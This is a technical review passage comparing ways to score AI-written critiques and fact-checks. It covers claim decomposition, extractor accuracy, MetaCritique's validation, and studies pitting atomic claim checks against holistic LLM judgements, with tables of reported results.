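*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that each verifier does best with claims of a particular size. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model that looked up evidence was most confident about claims containing two pieces of information rather than one. The team trained a small program to decide, after each split, whether to split again, and rewarded it when the verifier became more confident. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

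That gain did not carry over to a later comparison. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, reran the program on six fact-checking tests and found that it hardly split at all:

| Extractor | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 65.5% |
| Program by Lu and colleagues | 1.66 | 65.9% |
| Extractor trained by Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8% |

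Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for identifying true texts and false texts, so it measures the fact-checker's performance. The intermediate number of claims gave the best result, but Lu's program ran with different models from the other two, so under-splitting may not be the only reason for its low score.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger of over-splitting for critique precision. Fact-checkers often call a text true only if every claim in it passes. Suppose a verifier labels true claims correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A true text with 8 claims then passes with probability 0.66, and one with 23 claims passes with probability 0.31. Critique precision is the share of claims that pass, so its expected value is 0.95 for both texts. The danger remains for all-or-nothing rules, such as Ryu and colleagues' rule that one false premise makes a whole argument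 misinformed.

### When the labels on the parts are wrong

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how a model judges a whole claim using its labelled parts. They split 399 complex claims from tweets about breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims.

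| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with all the evidence | 0.587 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts without labels, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Parts with predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
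| Parts with predicted labels, each with all the evidence | 0.434 |

Only the second row is a clear improvement on the first, and it needed people to label every part and find its evidence. In the last two rows, Qwen3-14B predicted the labels. These results varied more between runs, but the drop to 0.434 is too large to ignore. A practical system would usually also have imperfect labels and unsorted evidence. On MMM-Fact, another fact-checking dataset, splitting without labels or sorted evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

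The team also argues that a wrong label does more harm than no label. A second, smaller model was clearly worse than Qwen3-14B at labelling the parts (macro-F1 of 0.458 against 0.569), but it used the label "unverified" more than twice as often. Whole-claim results with its labels were almost as good, at 0.584 with sorted evidence and 0.442 without. This is consistent with the argument, but two models are too few to settle it, and Qwen3-14B's labels still gave slightly better results with sorted evidence.

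MetaCritique resembles the setup with unsorted evidence because its grading model gets the same texts for every claim. But it counts the labels instead of asking a model to reach a verdict from them, so there is no reason to expect the same collapse. The safer lesson for critiques is to give the grading model the passage each claim is about and let it answer "undetermined".

### Extractors on real reviews

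The fact-checking studies use biographies, tweets and encyclopedia facts, but Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared five extractors on peer reviews. They matched each extractor's claims against a reference list. Precision here is the share of the extractor's claims that match the list, and recall is the share of the list that the extractor found.

| Extractor | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
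|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenice | 739 | 0.872 | 0.538 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3-4B | 923 | 0.889 | 0.587 | 0.707 |
| Gemma | 2,464 | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.811 |
| o4-mini | – | 0.990 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 0.994 | 0.849 | 0.915 |

The extractors missed claims far more often than they invented them. They missed 15% to 46% of the reference claims, while only 1% to 13% of the claims they listed had no match.

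Gemma also seems to over-split or repeat claims. It produced about 2.6 times as many matching claims as Qwen3-4B but covered only 1.3 times as many reference claims, so it produced about twice as many matching claims for each reference claim it covered.

The top score may be inflated because one of the two best extractors was scored against a reference list it had generated. The paper is inconsistent about which one, naming o4-mini in one place and GPT-5-mini in another. GPT-5-mini also judged which claims matched. A person who rechecked 150 of the matching decisions agreed with 89.3% of them, which supports the judging but doesn't remove the advantage of having generated the list.

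The team nevertheless chose Qwen3-4B to build its benchmark because it is cheap to run and anyone can rerun it. In the team's view, a missing claim only reduces coverage, whereas a badly formed one spoils the test. The choice is reasonable for a benchmark of verifiers but would be riskier for scoring critics, because a score that matches lists of claims gives a critic no credit for points the extractor misses, even if they are its best. Qwen3-4B's claims were also not especially well formed, scoring 0.45 out of 1 for containing exactly one checkable assertion and 0.52 for making sense on their own.

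### Four models and the same conclusion

Gusev's November 2026 study shows that a conclusion can hold despite these errors. It tracks how overlap between reviewers has changed as language models have spread into reviewing, across about 510,000 reviews of 157,000 papers. GPT-6 Luna lists the problems in each review, then groups those that several reviewers of the same paper share. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

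Besides the rise at ICLR from 12.0% to 21.3%, Gusev found that two reviews flagged by a detector as probably written or edited by a language model overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. The difference was 3.0 points at ICLR in 2024–2025, 4.5 points at ICLR in 2026–2027, and 5.4 points in five journal sources.

Luna's extraction agrees well with human annotation. It quoted from 96.7% of the criticisms that Kim and colleagues' team had marked by hand, and only 0.7% of its claims fell outside every marked criticism.

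Three other models then repeated both steps on a sample of 510 papers, and on 90 sets that mixed reviews of different papers:

| Model | Overlap, same paper | Overlap, different papers | Flagged minus unflagged pairs | ICLR 2027 minus 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.1% | 0.4% | +7.4 points | +7.0 points |
| Sol 6.1 | 10.9% | 0.5% | +6.1 points | +9.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.8% | 0.5% | +4.2 points | +7.9 points |
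| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 1.0% | +10.0 points | +9.6 points |

Overlap ranges from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on the model, but all four show a rise at ICLR and more overlap between flagged reviews. The evidence for the rise is stronger because its 95% interval excludes zero for every model, while the interval for flagged reviews includes zero for one. Reviews of different papers should share almost no problems, and the second column shows that the models rarely merge unrelated problems.

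For a single paper, the models are much less reliable. Luna's overlap differed from another model's by 5.5 points on average, about half the typical overlap. An editor could not use these figures to say that one pair of reviewers had worked less independently than another.

As with the ranking in the formula with *s* and *f*, the contrasts hold because an error that affects both sides equally changes the size of a difference but not its sign. Gusev also found an error that differed between papers with and without flagged reviews. For every 100 matches that a majority of the other models found, Luna found 101 in papers with flagged reviews but only 87 in papers without them. Luna therefore exaggerated the difference between the two groups, which was 5.9 points with Luna's grouping but 3.9 to 5.1 points when the other models did the grouping.

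Within a paper, Luna's error was about the same for flagged and unflagged pairs. The gap between them stayed at 7.0 to 7.4 points when the model that did the grouping was changed. The check on unflagged pairs relies on only 70 matches, but the design is good because comparing critiques of the same work removes many errors that depend on the work.

Errors that depend on style remain, so Gusev tested those separately. Luna either polished human reviews written before ChatGPT or rewrote them from an outline of their points. Overlap at ICLR rose by 0.5 points after polishing and 0.9 points after rewriting, less than the gaps of 3.0 and 4.5 points. A review's wording can therefore explain only part of the difference.

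Nobody checked the grouping by hand, because no public dataset has human labels for which criticisms match across reviews. If all four models confuse the same kinds of criticism, measuring their agreement won't reveal the error.

### Which fixes work

Requiring a verbatim quotation for each claim is the easiest way to guard against invented claims, because a program can search the critique for the quotation and reject the claim if the words are not there. Quotations also help with omissions, since a person can read just the sentences that contain no quoted text. They don't prevent distortion, because an extractor can copy "may be due to chance" correctly and still write a claim without the "may".

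A support filter can catch extracted claims that the original sentence doesn't support. It should use a different model from the extractor, for the reasons above. It won't recover omitted claims, and Wanner and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't make different extractors agree.

Removing duplicate claims changes the score most when sentences are rewritten with added context before splitting. In the *DNDSCORE* experiments without added context, the Core filter, which removes duplicates, cut the number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0 but lowered the score only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Adding context repeated the same background facts across many claims, and removing duplicates then lowered the score from 44.6% to 40.9%. The filter still kept several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

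Running several extractors on the same sample shows which conclusions depend on the choice of extractor. If two critics swap ranks when the extractor changes, the scores can't show which critic is better. A ranking that stays the same across extractors is more reliable, although the extractors may still share a bias.

Finding shared biases requires human annotators, who can compare a sample of critiques with their claim lists and then label the claims to estimate *s* and *f*. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the standard errors would be about 0.03 for an *s* of 0.9 and 0.04 for an *f* of 0.2. The sample should include claims from every critic in the comparison, because a single pair of values would hide the differences in style that can reverse a ranking.

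## Whether splitting beats one overall judgement

An overall judgement takes one call to a language model. MetaCritique makes about 15 checks per critique, on top of the calls that write the references and extract the claims, and any of these steps can introduce an error. The extra work is worthwhile only if the scores are more accurate or more useful. Few researchers have compared the two approaches on critiques, and when they have, the two graders often had different information.

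### Arguments on both sides

Small checks should be easier than one overall judgement. In *Prosa*, a benchmark of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Jr. (2026) argues that giving an overall mark means weighing many qualities at once. This requires a strong model, hides the reasons for the mark and makes the mark hard to reproduce.

Overall scores can vary when a model rates the same answer more than once. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated the same chatbot answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two answers a strictly higher score only 50.1% of the time. Overall scores may also depend on length. In *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that criticize answers about images, GPT-4.1 tended to give longer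 critiques higher scores.

Splitting also lets a reader see where a score comes from. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose correctly. The reasons o3 gave matched three of a human expert's four points, including that the losing set broke the limit and never named the product. The reasons o3-mini gave, such as the appeal of emoji, matched none. Two grading models, one much weaker than the other, produced almost the same scores when they did the matching (R² of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). This suggests that matching reasons may not require a strong grader, although two graders can share a mistake. The study did not compare the scores with overall ratings of the same reasons.

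Splitting takes more work than one overall judgement, and a grader who checks claims one at a time may not consider the critique as a whole. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns that splitting can break up a judgement of completeness and make large omissions harder to notice. MetaCritique's recall detects omissions, but only of points in the reference critique. Someone who reads the whole critique can notice that it never mentions a fatal flaw, even if the reference doesn't list that flaw.

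Good individual reasons also don't guarantee a sound overall judgement. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving reasons that matched a human's, it began to pick answers that its own reasons did not support, so they had to reward the final choice as well.

### MetaCritique's validation

In 2024, Sun's team published the best-known test comparing splitting critiques into claims with giving each critique one overall score. They took 100 questions with flawed answers from an existing dataset covering question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarization. Each answer already had one human-written critique, and the team added two more from models picked at random from a group of eight, for a total of 300 critiques.

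GPT-4 wrote the references and extracted the claims. Two postgraduate students then did the labelling that GPT-4 normally does, and a third checked their work. The team calculated precision, recall and F1 from the students' labels and called the results *gold scores*.

GPT-4's labels matched the students' for 85% to 89% of the claims, depending on the task and the type of critique. Another student, who labelled a sample of 100 claims, matched them 85% to 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe GPT-4's performance as near-human, but one of its four figures is only slightly better than a grader would get by calling every claim true. The students labelled 290 of the 331 claims in the human-written critiques true, so that grader would have matched 87.6% of their labels. GPT-4 matched 295, or 89.1%.

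The other three figures are better evidence. In model-written critiques, 71.9% of the claims were true, so labelling every claim true would have matched 71.9% of the labels, while GPT-4 matched 88.0%. In the recall task, about half the reference claims were covered, so always giving the same label would have matched only about half the labels.

The team next compared several automatic scores with the gold F1. The single rating in the table is a score from 1 to 7 that GPT-4 gave the whole critique. The values are Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two scores and 0 means no linear relation.

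| Score | Human-written critiques | Model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 rating | 0.508 | 0.390 |
| MetaCritique precision | 0.355 | 0.667 |
| MetaCritique recall | 0.844 | 0.831 |
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.841 | 0.886 |
| MetaCritique F1, open models as graders | 0.730 | 0.709 |

MetaCritique's F1 is far closer to the gold F1 than the single rating is, even when weaker open models do the grading. For human-written critiques, recall alone does as well as F1. The team suggests that people make few factual mistakes, so the precision scores of their critiques are too similar to tell the critiques apart.

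A final experiment tested whether better critiques lead to better answers. GPT-4 revised each answer twice, once using each of the two model-written critiques, and GPT-4 and human judges compared the revisions. The critique with the higher F1 tended to produce the better revision, and F1 predicted this better than precision or recall alone.

### What the correlations leave out

The gold scores are only partly human, because the students worked from GPT-4's reference answers, reference critiques and lists of claims. Any mistake in those affects the gold and automatic scores in the same way.

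Ben's critique of the Moon answer makes five claims, three of them true. Suppose GPT-4 fails to extract his false claim that the Earth's shadow never reaches the Moon. GPT-4 and the students would then label the same four claims and agree perfectly on a precision of 3/4, when the correct score is 3/5. If GPT-4's reference critique left out the cause of the phases, neither GPT-4 nor the students would penalize a critic for ignoring it. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 labels a given list of claims much as people do, but it cannot reveal errors in the list or in the references.

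Correlation is also unaffected by any error that raises or lowers every score by the same amount. In a separate ranking of critics, GPT-4's labels gave human critiques from the same dataset an average recall of 60.65%, while the students' labels for the 100 human critiques gave 50.97%. If these are the same critiques, GPT-4 overstated their recall by almost ten points, which a correlation of 0.84 does not show.

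The comparison with the single rating has a different problem. GPT-4 was asked for a rating tied to the critic's verdict, not for an estimate of F1. Under the instructions, a critique with the wrong verdict should get a 2, one with the right verdict should get at least a 4, and the top marks go to critiques that identify the most important errors and suggest useful fixes.

A grader who followed these instructions perfectly would still rank some critiques differently from F1. In the Kevin and Nick example, Vicuna-33B's critique called a wrong answer correct, so it should get a 2, but its F1 is 0.51. If another critic wrote only "The answer is wrong," that critique should get a 4. Its precision would be 1 and it would cover one of the five reference claims, so its F1 would be 0.33. The second critique would get the higher rating but the lower F1, even with both scored correctly. Some of the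 gap between 0.390 and 0.886 must come from differences like this.

GPT-4 also had less information when it gave the single rating. It saw the question, the answer and the critique, but not the reference answer it had when labelling claims for precision. This matters because GPT-4 labelled claims less accurately without a reference answer prepared in advance.

The team also had GPT-4 compare two critiques and pick the better one. This is closer to a fair comparison because the instructions mention both accuracy and comprehensiveness, but GPT-4 again had no reference answer. MetaCritique agreed with the gold standard more often, even with open models as graders. However, the "better" critique in this test was the one with the higher gold F1, and the students never said which critique they preferred.

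### Two partial answers

Some of the team's other results do not depend on the gold scores. Annotators who could see the original critiques gave GPT-4's lists of claims average ratings of at least 6.57 out of 7. Their guidelines allowed no more than a 4 for a list that left out important claims. The average for model-written critiques was 6.57, which is 0.43 below the maximum. A rating of 4 or lower is at least 3 below the maximum, so at most 14% of these ratings (0.43/3) can have been that low.

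The same reasoning works for the reference answers. A wrong one should get no more than a 3, and the average was 6.51, so at most 12% of the ratings (0.49/4) can have been for answers the annotators considered wrong. Serious failures that the annotators could spot therefore seem to have been uncommon. But the ratings don't show how much the remaining errors changed the critics' scores, or whether they affected some critics more than others. The ratings are also overall judgements, which splitting is supposed to improve on.

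The revision test is stronger evidence in one respect, because human judges compared the revised answers without using claims or gold scores. It suggests that MetaCritique's scores track something useful. However, GPT-4 wrote the references and made the revisions, so it may have revised better when a critique agreed with its own output. It was also told to act on every suggestion, which makes a wrong verdict more harmful than it would be for a reader who can ignore bad advice.

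The test also cannot show that splitting was responsible. A grader with a good reference answer can tell which critique has the right verdict whether or not it splits the critiques into claims, and following that critique will usually give a better revision. To isolate the effect of splitting, the team would have had to give the reference answer to the single-rating grader too.

### Judging with and without a human critique

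Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with the 49 hand-labelled critiques they used to choose the reward for RM-NLHF. They tested how well grading models reproduced the labels, either by judging each critique directly or by extracting its core arguments and computing F1 against a human critique.

| Grading model | Judged directly | F1 on core arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (0.73) | 45 of 49 (0.92) |
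| GPT-5-mini | 24 of 49 (0.49) | 42 of 49 (0.86) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 49 (0.27) | 36 of 49 (0.73) |

The sample is small, but Gemini's gain is probably not luck. Even in the least favourable case, where the two methods never fail on the same critique, a gap this large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. When judging directly, the two smaller models each matched the labels of fewer than 25 of the 49 critiques. That is worse than giving every critique the more common label, which must match at least 25.

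Only the second method, though, could compare the critique with one that an expert had already written. The direct grader had to work out for itself what was wrong with the two answers. The second method's advantage may therefore come partly from the expert critique and not from splitting alone. Access to that critique would also help weak graders most, which fits the larger gains of the smaller models.

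An overall grader can also use a reference. In *MM-CRITIC*, the grading model sees a reference critique with a set score of 8 and scores other critiques relative to it. If Wang's team had tried something similar, we could learn more about splitting from the difference between the two columns.

Two studies from earlier sections avoid this imbalance, with opposite results. Ryu and colleagues' graders did better on single premises than on whole criticisms, while in Naik and colleagues' work, GPT-4o's overall ratings of code reviews were closer to human ratings than CRScore's were. Both comparisons are imperfect, because in the first the students' labels changed along with the size of the unit, and in the second the overall grader was a much stronger model than the models CRScore used.

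### Which text to split

The survey's warning about completeness cites an experiment by Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. It deals with answers, not critiques, but it is the most carefully controlled comparison of splitting with an overall judgement. Each grading model saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang kept these inputs the same and varied only the instructions:

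- split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference;
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each;
- do both;
- split nothing, and judge the candidate as a whole using a rubric that mentions correctness, completeness and unsupported details.

The table shows accuracy on 400 candidates from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers. The last column shows the amount of text the models read and wrote, relative to the rubric's.

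| What the grader splits | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | – |
| Candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 16–19% |
| Reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 28–29% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 71–74% |

Splitting the candidate was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the rubric, and a fourth model, Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern. Splitting the reference was 12 to 21 points more accurate than the rubric. Splitting both used the most text, but its accuracy was between that of the rubric and that of splitting the reference.

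The difference comes from incomplete answers. Half of the candidates gave only the first half of the right answers, and the correct label for these was "partially supported". Everything in such a candidate may be true, so a list of its claims doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete candidates when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference. In a smaller test, Zhang added a request to consider completeness to the instructions for splitting the candidate, but this method still did worse than the rubric.

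The results differed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its bad candidates contradict the reference instead of leaving things out. Splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as the rubric for all four models, and clearly better for two.

For critiques, splitting the candidate corresponds to measuring precision, and splitting the reference to measuring recall. The experiment supports using both, since each reveals a fault that the other misses. The weaker result for doing both at once may not apply to MetaCritique. Zhang's graders had to make both lists and choose one label in a single call, whereas MetaCritique checks each claim in a separate call and combines the results with a formula.

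It is less clear how far the advantage of splitting the reference extends, because the labels came from a rule rather than human judgement. Every "supported" candidate was an exact copy of the reference, and every incomplete ASQA candidate lacked half of the listed answers. A grader that lists the contents of the reference and looks for each item therefore does almost exactly the check that defines the label.

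Zhang tested how much this matters by hand-labelling 60 of the candidates, 20 from each of three datasets. The new labels differed from the constructed ones in nine cases, all incomplete ASQA candidates that Zhang considered good enough to count as supported. One gave the correct ratification date for the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but omitted the date Congress passed it, which the reference included.

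Those nine changes reversed the ranking. With the constructed labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 56 of the 60 candidates when it split the reference, 50 when it used the rubric and 49 when it split the candidate. With Zhang's labels, it was right on 51, 53 and 54 respectively, and the other two models also did best by splitting the candidate and worst by splitting the reference. The gap between the rubric and splitting the candidate was only one or two cases, and one person's labels are weak evidence of what most people would prefer. But the reversal shows that the best method depends on whether a correct but incomplete answer should pass.

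Another check used 100 answers that two models wrote, which makes it more like scoring real critiques. Graders that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers as supported. For all three grading models, the rubric agreed with the labels more often than splitting the candidate did. The labels were unreliable, since nobody had verified that the full answers were complete, and 25 of the answers meant to be shortened were no shorter. Still, a grader that requires every item in a reference will probably reject a lot of reasonable work. This would be a serious problem for critiques, because experts reviewing the same paper share so few points.

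### What a fair test would need

In a fair test on critiques, both graders would use the same model, see the same reference answer and reference critique, and have similar amounts of compute. With the compute needed for 15 claim checks, a grader could rate the whole critique 15 times and average the ratings. This would remove much of the random variation between ratings, though not a consistent preference for long critiques. The human judgements would have to come from people who had read the whole critique without seeing a list of claims prepared by one of the graders.

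Recent studies provide parts of such a test. For *PaperCritic* (2026), a method of training AI reviewers, three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven conference submissions. They rated how sound each point was, how closely it related to the submission's claims and how serious the problem was. A model's agreement with the experts was 0.624, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.597. A model can therefore grade single points about as consistently as an expert, but this doesn't show that adding up the grades gives a better score than rating the whole review.

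*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic method for interpreting whole critiques. Language models compared two answers and explained which was better, and an entailment model then labelled which answer each explanation favoured. Human annotators labelled 390 explanations and agreed with the entailment model on 72% of them, whereas two annotators labelling the same explanation agreed 92% of the time. The entailment model also overrated bad critiques. When the original choice was wrong, it labelled 14% of the explanations as favouring the right answer, compared with 2% for the annotators.

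The same study includes two sentence-level measures. One resembles precision and measures how far a human's explanation supports the model's sentences. The other resembles recall and measures how far the model's explanation covers the human's sentences. As expected, average coverage was higher when the model had chosen the right answer (36% to 39%) than when it had not (21% to 23%). But the team did not check either measure against human judgement, so the study can't show whether they are better than judging the explanation as a whole.

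*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) may have the most suitable human labels. Language models looked for mistakes in the individual steps of AI agents that were handling customer requests or writing code, and experienced data scientists read 1,131 of the resulting critiques in full. They judged 49% to be right about both the location of the mistake and the reason, 26% to be right only about the location, and 25% to be false alarms. Agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, on a sample that all three annotators labelled, so people can judge short critiques reliably without splitting them.

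Pisupati and colleagues leave automatic grading of these critiques to future work. One grader could choose among the three labels directly, while another could check the location and the reason as separate claims. Both would use the same model and the same record of the agent's work. This comparison would test only precision, because the annotators did not look for mistakes that the critics had missed.
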